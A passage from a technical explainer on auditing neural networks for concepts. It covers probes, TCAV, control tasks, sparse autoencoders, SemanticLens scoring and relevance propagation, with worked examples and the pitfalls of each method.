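The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. The probes were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images in which experts had marked the feature as absent, but directions for opposite features were often the most similar to each other. For example, "regular blood vessels" was positively related only to "irregular blood vessels", probably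 because the two probes shared the same negatives. Many of the TCAV scores still looked convincing, because they agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for these features.

### Telling the failures apart

A probe can mislead an auditor in four main ways, and accuracy on ordinary images separates them only into two pairs.

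| What is wrong | Linear probe on new ordinary images | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network lacks the concept | Near chance | More flexible probes also fail |
| The network encodes the concept non-linearly | Near chance | A more flexible probe succeeds |
| The probe learned a correlate | Accurate | Accuracy falls on examples without the correlate |
| The network encodes the concept but does not use it | Accurate | Accuracy holds on such examples, but removing the concept barely changes the output |

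The test images must be ones the probe wasn't trained on, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when a layer has far more activations than there are training examples. All 148 ordinary probes in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study classified their training images perfectly. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear probes can also do well on control tasks, in which the labels are random.

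A control task for language gives every word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real concept, its accuracy on the concept is little evidence that the network has the concept.

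A model can encode a concept non-linearly. For example, the concept might be present only when exactly one of two neurons is active. A linear probe fails here because no straight line separates those cases from the others, but a small neural network could learn the rule. But Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations do not contain the concept. A flexible probe therefore needs a control task even more than a linear one.

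Probes on language models can also detect a correlate instead of the intended concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually detects how common a word is. Swapping backgrounds has no direct equivalent in text, but auditors can check whether a probe is specific to its concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested each of its probes on the labels of unrelated concepts, where a specific probe should do no better than chance. Its probes for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, passed this test.

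Auditors can also train probes for one concept on different sets of examples and compare the directions. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images, and the directions agreed to some extent. For one model, InternVL3.5, the paper suggests that the probes may have detected which object was in the scene more than whether any object was there. If something else accompanies the concept in all of the data, neither check would reveal that a probe had learned it instead.

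An auditor needs more than a probe to find out whether a network uses a concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a language model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Ablating the parts that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed the output. Ablating the parts that mattered only to the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe's score. Much of what the probe detected therefore played little part in that model's output.

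### Testing graders of spoken English

Automatic graders of spoken English now inform decisions about immigration and employment, so it matters whether their scores depend on who is speaking. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) tested two graders on recordings of 1,657 people taking a business English test. One is based on the language model BERT and receives only a transcript, while the other is based on the speech model Whisper and also receives the audio.

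These graders output a score rather than a class, so Labroo and colleagues replaced the TCAV score with 1 minus the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. A value below 1 means the concept raises the predicted score, a value above 1 means it lowers the predicted score, and a value of 1 means it has no effect.

In one layer of the Whisper grader, a probe could identify the speaker's gender with 85.0% accuracy, but the sensitivity to gender was 1.02. The layer has 2,048 activations, so a random direction would typically have a sensitivity about that far from 1. In the same layer, the sensitivity to reaching at least level A2, a basic level of English, was 0.83, so the measure could detect a concept that ought to affect the score. The grader therefore appears to encode gender without using it. Labroo and colleagues measured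 the probe's accuracy on the same speakers they trained it on, so the 85.0% may overstate how clearly the layer encodes gender.

The result for the BERT grader was more ambiguous. In its second layer, the sensitivity to being a native speaker of Dutch was 0.52, which suggests that this concept raises the score considerably. But human examiners had also given the Dutch speakers higher marks, by an average of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The direction for "Dutch" may therefore partly represent good English, and the grader could be responding to that rather than to the speaker's first language.

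Labroo and colleagues also trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. These probes could detect first languages that ordinary linear probes had missed, although having more features makes it easier to fit the training speakers. When the researchers converted the new directions back into the original activations, most of the measured effects shrank. The sensitivity for Dutch in the BERT grader moved from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor who used only the autoencoder would have seen little reason to investigate it.

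## Listing the concepts a model has learned

Probes test for concepts that an auditor already has in mind. To find others, the auditor chooses which components of the network to list and then works out what each one responds to.

### Neurons or features

Neurons are the obvious components to list because they are already part of the network. Dreyer and colleagues found that they worked well in a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier. However, more neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts, in narrow networks such as ResNet18, and neurons were less clear in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.

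Neurons in language models are even harder to use as entries in an inventory of concepts. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron in the X-ray classifier responded to both lung opacity and the hospital's label, an auditor could not classify it as valid or spurious, and ablating it would remove both concepts.

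Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate concepts that share neurons. They rely on an assumption that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, an essay defending the method: a whole dataset may contain a huge number of concepts, but a single text or image contains only a few. The autoencoder takes the activations h of one layer and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

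It then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction in activation space, eᵢ contains the weights that detect the feature, bᵢ is a number and c is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

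Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also rebuild them as 2 times the third direction, with a penalty of only 2λ, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the description that uses one feature. As in this example, an autoencoder can list more concepts than the layer has neurons. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input.

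Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word). The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

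Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of the features examined in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The features were also easier to describe than neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

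### Naming the components of an image model

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was one of the first systematic ways to name neurons. It enlarges a neuron's activation map to the size of the image and compares the map with regions that people have marked as objects, parts or textures. It then names the neuron after the concept whose regions match the map best. CLIP-Dissect, published in 2022, does not need marked images. It uses CLIP to score how well each image fits each candidate label, then picks the label whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

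Dreyer and colleagues point out a weakness of methods that reduce each image to one activation per neuron. A neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes will both respond to nearly every photograph of a face, so their activations look almost the same. SemanticLens therefore examines the part of each image that the neuron responds to:

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the neuron most. On ImageNet, 30 images were enough for a stable result.
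2. Trace the neuron's activation back to the pixels and crop the image to the relevant part, leaving out pixels with less than 1% of the highest relevance.
3. Use CLIP to turn each crop into a point vᵢ.
4. Average the n points: ϑ = (1/n) Σ vᵢ.

The average, ϑ, is the neuron's position in CLIP's space. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that vary from crop to crop. To name the neuron, the auditor scores each label on a list by measuring how similar ϑ is to CLIP's point for that label and subtracting ϑ's similarity to the point for an empty caption. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, or no label if that score is below a threshold.

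In the last layer of their ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons, Dreyer and colleagues assigned the label "dog" most often, followed by "insect" (34 neurons), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). Earlier layers had relatively more labels for colours and textures.

This naming step still needs a list of words, but the list can be a general vocabulary instead of a specification for the task. An auditor can also group the neurons by position before naming them. In an older version of ResNet50, one group lay far from all the others, and its neurons responded to Chinese text, a known spurious concept in ImageNet.

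To test the names, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 images for each label and measured a neuron's average activation a on each set. They scored a label by where its activation fell between the neuron's lowest and highest averages:

score = (a(label) − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

A score of 1 means that no other label on the list activates the neuron more. On VGG networks, an older design, SemanticLens often scored below CLIP-Dissect when the list was long (1,344 labels in one case). Scores are less informative in early layers, where even random labels scored close to 0.5. Probably none of the labels suited those neurons, so the highest and lowest averages were close together.

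### Measuring how clear a component is

Before relying on a name, an auditor needs to know whether the component has a single theme at all. Dreyer and colleagues measure clarity as the average similarity between all pairs of the component's example images:

clarity = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

To measure polysemanticity, they use a standard clustering method to split the examples into two groups, A and B, and compare the sums of the groups' points:

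polysemanticity = 1 − cos(Σ v in A, Σ v in B)

Suppose a neuron has four examples, two of cats at (1, 0) and two of cars at (0, 1). Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0, so the clarity is 1/3. The two groups point in perpendicular directions, so the polysemanticity is 1. If all four examples showed cats at (1, 0), the clarity would be 1 and the polysemanticity 0. Low clarity can also come from distracting backgrounds or from a concept so abstract that its examples look unrelated.

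In studies with more than 218 participants recruited online, these measures and a related measure of similarity between components correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. In one task, participants picked the odd one out of three sets of images, two of which came from the same neuron. They were right 85.6% of the time, while comparing the sets' average positions gave the right answer over 97% of the time.

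Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have rushed. They also discarded results from participants who performed poorly, including 49 of 108 in the odd-one-out study, which may have raised the correlations. The measures are still a low-effort way to decide which components need a closer look. But they use only the examples that activate a component most strongly, so a neuron can appear perfectly clear and still respond more weakly to something else.

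### Describing the features of a language model

A language model's features usually get their descriptions from another language model, which does not need a list of candidate labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate the feature most.
2. Ask a language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, to describe briefly what they have in common.
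3. Assemble 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the feature at various strengths and 50 are random texts that do not.
4. Give a separate copy of the model only the description, and ask it which of the test texts activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give about 0.5. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well on this test. If a feature responds only to tennis, the description "sport" would score almost as well as "tennis", because few random texts mention any sport. Adding contrasting examples, such as texts about football, would show the difference.

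Templeton and colleagues tested four features more closely. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 examples that activated each feature matched the feature's description. The examples with the strongest activations matched very well, but those with weaker activations matched less well. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. They had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may match its description less well.

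The descriptions can also be hard to use. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe 36,864 features from one layer of a small model, SmolLM2. One description covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which looks like several concepts. Tens of thousands of descriptions are too many to read carefully, so Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a map that groups similar ones and lets users zoom in on a group.

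Liu and Deng (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They argue that descriptions based on activating texts are only correlational, because they do not specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature is active. Liu and Deng instead used the model's weights to calculate which tokens each feature makes more likely to come next. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and the model's representation of them, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models.

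The share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, and a feature that fails can still be meaningful. For example, a feature for an abstract theme such as inner conflict might not favour any small set of tokens. The features that passed did have the predicted effect: in 88–100% of pairs at each layer tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed. Descriptions of most of the other features would need separate evidence of what those features do.

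### Concepts the inventory leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They gave the model each borough's name and checked the descriptions of the five most active features. This method would have missed any borough feature that ranked lower, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

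Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have their own feature. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N features in use had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in N tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. Auditors are therefore least likely to find rare concepts, including important ones such as an obscure poison.

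Korznikov and colleagues measured omissions directly by constructing data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations, each mixing about 20 of these directions. Some directions appeared far more often than others. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

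The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts, so these percentages may not apply to a real model. But they show that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them. So the 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't measure how many of the model's concepts the dictionary contains.

### Features that fail to activate

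Even a feature with a good description may fail to activate on many inputs that fit the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the share of suitable inputs that activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating texts for each feature, asked it to write ten similar ones and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. This method doesn't rely on the feature's description, which might be wrong.

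One test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts meant to imitate their activating examples, and 23 of these responded to no more than a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain the failures, because people judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

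One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. An auditor who used the maths feature to find mathematical texts would miss the ones about algebra.

Larger dictionaries contained more concepts, but their features were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages describe only the features that were easiest to test, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

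Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of features, meaning whether they stay active when a text is paraphrased, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model, and classed features as rare if they were active on 0.5–5% of tokens. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and allowed more features to be active at once, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Sensitivity stayed above 0.95 for features active on at least half of all tokens.

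Huang and colleagues then varied the number of active features, k, and the size of the dictionary separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. TopK keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature just above the cutoff can drop out after a small change in wording. Of the active features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Training the autoencoder to keep features ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

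The two studies seem to disagree, because Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose slightly when more features could be active. A likely reason is that Tian and colleagues imitated mostly texts that activate a feature strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak. Allowing more active features adds many weak activations, which are the least stable. The studies also disagree about the effect of dictionary size, but Huang and colleagues' largest dictionary had only 12,288 features, so size may matter only at a larger scale. Auditors can more safely rely on strong activations and treat a feature's inactivity as weak evidence that a concept is absent.

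### Would another dictionary give the same list?

The concepts in an inventory, and therefore the number of unexpected ones, depend on the dictionary the auditor trains as well as on the model. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. A group of earthquake features appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

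Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual quality scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They built three baselines for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first fixed the feature directions at random values and trained everything else. The second fixed the weights that detect each feature at random values instead. The third trained the feature directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

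In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted activations, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on detecting known concepts with a few features, and the trained autoencoders scored 0.72. The third test was to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts. The baselines scored 0.73 on it, and the trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

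The baselines were not equally random, however. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a real concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, enough to allow substantial learning. The stricter baselines did noticeably worse on some tests. With fixed random directions, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training, and scores on the fact-changing test fell to about 0.6. When the detecting weights were random, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

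Training therefore improves the features, but a high description score does not establish that a feature is one of the model's own units, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. An auditor can use the same baselines to measure how much better a real dictionary performs.

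### The case for using them anyway

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, while accepting evidence that simpler tools handle known ones better. In 113 detection tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. This is unsurprising, because the features are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information. Another evaluation found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

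In all of these tasks, somebody had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues contrast them with open questions, such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it. A researcher may know the concept of surprise without having guessed that it predicts clicks. A probe is no use until somebody makes that guess, but an autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts to check.

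Auditors can use probes to check for the concepts in the specification and an inventory to look for unexpected ones. Even an unstable dictionary can help with that search, because a feature only has to suggest a concept that the auditor can then test by other means. But these tests reveal little about concepts the inventory leaves out.

### What "missing" can mean

Suppose an inventory of the X-ray classifier has no entry for lung opacity. The classifier may really lack the concept, but there are several other possible reasons:

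- The images used for the inventory included too few cases of opacity.
- A component responds to opacity but has the wrong name.
- The concept is spread over several components. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".
- The dictionary is too small to give the concept its own feature.

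To find out why a concept such as opacity is missing from the list, an auditor can run X-rays that show opacity through the network and inspect the components that respond, whatever their labels. If none stands out, the auditor can train probes on the original activations, which contain information that the autoencoder may have lost. There is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the concept only if flexible probes also fail on well-chosen examples. With a language model, an auditor can also ask questions that require the concept, as Templeton and colleagues did with the London boroughs.

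The same caution applies when an inventory has no entry for an unwanted concept, such as the hospital's label. Wrongly concluding that the model lacks the concept is more dangerous here, because it looks like good news. An auditor can estimate how often an inventory omits concepts the model has by choosing a set that the model has been shown to have and counting how many are listed. If only 60% are, the absence of an equally common unwanted concept gives little reassurance that the model lacks it.

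## Scoring learned concepts as expected, missing, unexpected or harmful

Once an auditor has an inventory, they compare it with the specification. SemanticLens gives each component two scores, one for how well it fits the list of valid concepts and one for how well it fits the list of spurious ones. It also measures the component's relevance, or how much it contributes to a given prediction.

### Two scores for each component

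SemanticLens represents component k by a point ϑₖ in CLIP's space, the average position of the image crops that activate it most. CLIP also supplies a point v for each phrase on the two lists, and a point ∅ for an empty prompt, such as "an image of" with no object named. If s is the cosine similarity between two points, Dreyer and colleagues define the scores as

a_valid(k) = max [ s(v, ϑₖ) − s(∅, ϑₖ) ], over all valid phrases v

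a_spur(k) = max [ s(v, ϑₖ) − s(∅, ϑₖ) ], over all spurious phrases v

CLIP gives almost any text some similarity to almost any image, so a similarity of 0.25 means little on its own. The similarity to the empty prompt is therefore subtracted as a baseline, and a positive score means that at least one phrase on the list fits the component better than the empty prompt does.

The table shows four components of an imaginary classifier for "ox". All the numbers are invented.

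| Component | Best valid similarity | Best spurious similarity | Empty prompt | a_valid | a_spur | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, curved horns | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 | +0.06 | −0.02 | Valid |
| B, palm trees | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.01 | +0.07 | Spurious |
| C, bells | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | Neither, so unexpected |
| D, brown patches | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | +0.05 | +0.04 | Both |

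Component D matches both "brown coat" on the valid list and "mud" on the spurious list. We can't tell from the scores whether it responds to fur, mud or anything brown, so somebody has to look at its example images.

The length of a list also affects the verdicts. Adding a phrase can raise a component's highest score but never lower it, so a long list will match more components, some by chance. An auditor can estimate the number of chance matches by scoring the same components against an equally long list written for an unrelated class.

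### Searching for missing concepts

To find missing concepts, the auditor takes each phrase v on the valid list and finds the component with the highest value of s(v, ϑₖ) − s(∅, ϑₖ). Suppose the similarities of "hooves" to components A to D are 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.22. After subtracting each component's similarity to the empty prompt, the values are −0.01, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.01. None is positive, so "hooves" is missing.

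A search always returns a best match, even when no component represents the concept. When Dreyer and colleagues searched their ImageNet classifier for "Hamburg", the closest neurons responded to ships and harbours. They describe these neurons as representing the city, but the neurons may only represent harbours.

Reading an inventory's labels is a less reliable way to find gaps, because each component gets only its best label. Dreyer and colleagues' labels for "ox" included six kinds of cattle and related animals. Some neurons matched "Water Buffalo", but none matched "Angus" or "Hereford". Herefords are reddish brown with white faces, and the list also contained "Brown" and "Face", so a neuron that responds to Herefords could have received one of those labels instead. Searching for each breed separately would avoid this problem.

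### How relevance is computed

The two scores describe what a component responds to, but a component can be active without affecting the answer. To measure its effect, SemanticLens uses concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed from an older method for finding the pixels that matter to a prediction. It works backwards through the network:

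1. Start with the output for one class, such as "ox", and ignore the outputs for all other classes.
2. Divide the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Input i has activation aᵢ and is connected to j with weight wᵢⱼ, so it receives (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, where zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to j.
3. Add up the relevance that each input receives from all the neurons it feeds into.
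4. Repeat for the layer below.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so an auditor can express each component's relevance as a share of the prediction. For example, suppose three components produce an "ox" output of 10. The horn component has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The palm tree component has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 4. The watermark component has an activation of 5 but a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing. The shares are 60%, 40% and 0%, even though the watermark component is the most active.

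Weights can also be negative. If the watermark component had a weight of −0.4, it would contribute −2 and the output would be 8. The shares would then be 75%, 50% and −25%. A component with negative relevance is evidence against the class, so an auditor should not add it to the components that support the answer.

The same procedure can locate a concept in the image. The auditor keeps the relevance of one component, sets the relevance of the others in its layer to 0 and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. SemanticLens uses this to crop a component's example images.

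Achtibat and colleagues found several neurons in the image classifier VGG-16 that responded to similar buttons but had different effects on its answers. On a picture of a remote control, two neurons for round buttons supported the answer "remote control" and a neuron for keyboard layouts counted against it. A fourth neuron was active but had no relevance to the answer. On a picture of a laptop, the keyboard neuron supported "laptop" and the round-button neurons counted against it.

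An unused spurious component therefore matters less than one that supports the answer, though it may still matter for another class or for unusual images. In an earlier layer of the same VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues examined a neuron that responded to thin white lettering in watermarks. It supported "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other classes whose photographs often had watermarks. But it also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiderwebs by their threads, which are valid features of those classes. An auditor should therefore judge the component separately for each class.

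Relevance can also help people recognise a fault. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues, participants judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. With concept relevance propagation and example images, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights important regions of an image, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. But the participants already knew about the border, so the study does not measure how well they would find a fault they had not been told about.

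### From verdicts to shares of a prediction

Suppose the four invented components account for 40%, 25%, 15% and 20% of one "ox" prediction. Adding up the relevances of the components with the same verdict gives the share of the prediction that depends on that kind of concept. With a cut-off of 0, 40% depends on valid concepts, 25% on spurious ones, 15% on unexpected ones and 20% on a component that matches both lists. If inspection showed that components C and D were both spurious, the spurious share would rise from 25% to 60%.

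With a cut-off of 0, even a very weak match counts, so an auditor might require a higher score. The table shows how changing the cut-off affects the same prediction.

| Cut-off | Valid | Spurious | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.045 | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.055 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 35% |
| 0.065 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

At 0.045, component D no longer matches the spurious list, so it is counted as valid and the classifier looks better. At 0.055, D matches neither list. At 0.065, component A also matches neither list, and the classifier appears to use no valid concepts, even though the network hasn't changed.

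No standard cut-off exists. Dreyer and colleagues use 0 in their audit, 0.01 to label the neurons for "ox", and 0.025 to count the kinds of concept in each layer. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of concepts in vision transformers, adapts the cut-off to the model. For CLIP, the average cut-off was 0.17, and about 309 neurons passed it. That study measured similarity differently, so its 0.17 is not comparable with SemanticLens's 0.025. An audit should report its results at several cut-offs, especially if a highly relevant component lies near one of them.

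The relevances in such a sum must also come from the same prediction. Dreyer and colleagues often describe a neuron by its highest relevance on any test image, which helps find neurons that sometimes matter a great deal. But the maxima for different neurons can come from different images, so adding them would not give a share of any one prediction.

### The ImageNet audit

Dreyer and colleagues applied the scores to ResNet50v2, a thoroughly trained version of the ResNet50 ImageNet classifier. For the class "ox", they examined the last layer before the output and discarded neurons whose relevance never reached 2.8% on the test images. Some of the remaining neurons matched valid phrases, such as "curved horns" and "short, rough fur". Others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "indian person", so the network was using the surroundings of oxen as evidence for the class.

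Dreyer and colleagues could list the concepts "palm trees" and "Indian people" as spurious because they had already found them by inspecting neurons that matched no label. The audit could measure these faults only after a person had looked at the unexpected components.

Relevance also helped to identify other classes for which the network used the same neurons. The neuron for Indian people was highly relevant for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the one for palm trees was relevant for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk". Correcting only the photographs of oxen might therefore leave the network using the same concepts for other classes.

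Dreyer and colleagues then compared the network's neurons with valid phrases for 26 more classes, including "shovel", "steel drum" and "screwdriver". Every class had at least one relevant neuron that did not match. For example, a neuron for children was relevant to "screwdriver".

This result is less severe than it may sound, because a class with nine good matches and one failure would still lack a complete match, and about 15 phrases cannot cover every good reason for recognising an object. The comparison for these classes used only valid phrases, so a low score could come from a spurious concept or from a good one that the designers forgot. The child neuron is a clear fault because children are not part of a screwdriver, but the overall result does not measure how much each class's predictions depended on such faults.

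VGG-16 scored lower than ResNet50v2, partly because many of its neurons were polysemantic. Suppose half of a neuron's example images show cats and are located at (1, 0) in CLIP's space, while the other half show cars and are located at (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), whose cosine similarity to each group is only 0.71. The neuron may match neither "cat" nor "car" well enough to pass the cut-off, even if both are on the valid list. Other VGG-16 neurons responded to abstract properties, such as a grey or silvery texture, that were not on the lists.

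A network can therefore score low because its components are hard to describe, even if the evidence it uses is no worse. Both networks appeared to use carts and savanna to recognise oxen, but only ResNet50v2 had relevant neurons that matched palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Its neurons had relevances of up to 60.8% for "ox", compared with 8.0% in VGG-16. Auditors find it harder to spot sound concepts or faults when a network spreads its evidence over many polysemantic neurons.

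Dreyer and colleagues found that wider and more accurate networks generally matched the valid lists better. These networks may have better reasons for their answers, clearer neurons or both, so comparing two networks by their scores is safest when their components are about equally clear.

### Auditing CLIP with two kinds of expectation

The ImageNet audit compares concepts with lists, but a component can also be suspicious because it matters more than usual. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evidence to audit CLIP itself, which can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of CLIP's image network and used SemanticLens to compare the features with text labels.

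They estimated a feature's relevance by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the match between image and text rises with that activation:

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y / ∂aⱼ

Here y is the match, measured as a cosine similarity, and aⱼ is the feature's activation. If the activation is 3 and the match rises by 0.01 per unit of activation, the relevance is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. This approximates how much the match would fall if the feature were inactive. The approximation can fail for large changes because the rate may change as the activation falls.

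To test the estimates, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues set the ten most relevant features to 0 one after another. The match fell faster than when they removed the most active features. In the two largest versions of CLIP they tested, some highly active features seemed to add nothing to the match or even to reduce it.

#### Relevant features that fit no label

To find features that have high relevance but fit every expected label poorly, an auditor chooses two thresholds and flags any feature whose relevance is at least the first and whose best label score is at most the second. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues used activation in place of relevance when they had no particular text to match. They kept features whose activation averaged above 3 on the 20 images that activated them most, and compared them with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a large extension of ImageNet.

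The flagged features included ones for clip art, video game graphics, US states, watermarks, car logos, and the letter O together with the digit 0. These were unexpected because the labels were mostly names of objects. A clip art feature would be reasonable in a model that has to match drawings with captions, so whether a feature counts as unexpected depends partly on the list of labels.

Many other features had no clear theme. Features that responded more strongly to their top images tended to have clearer themes (a correlation of 0.75), so restricting the search to strong activations also made the results easier to inspect. However, this restriction can make the search overlook a feature that activates weakly but matters to a particular prediction.

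#### Features that matter more than expected

The other search used CLIP's normal behaviour as the expectation. For each ImageNet class, the auditors calculated the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of every feature's relevance on about 200 images of that class. They then looked for images of other classes that nevertheless matched the class name well, and calculated

z = (Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

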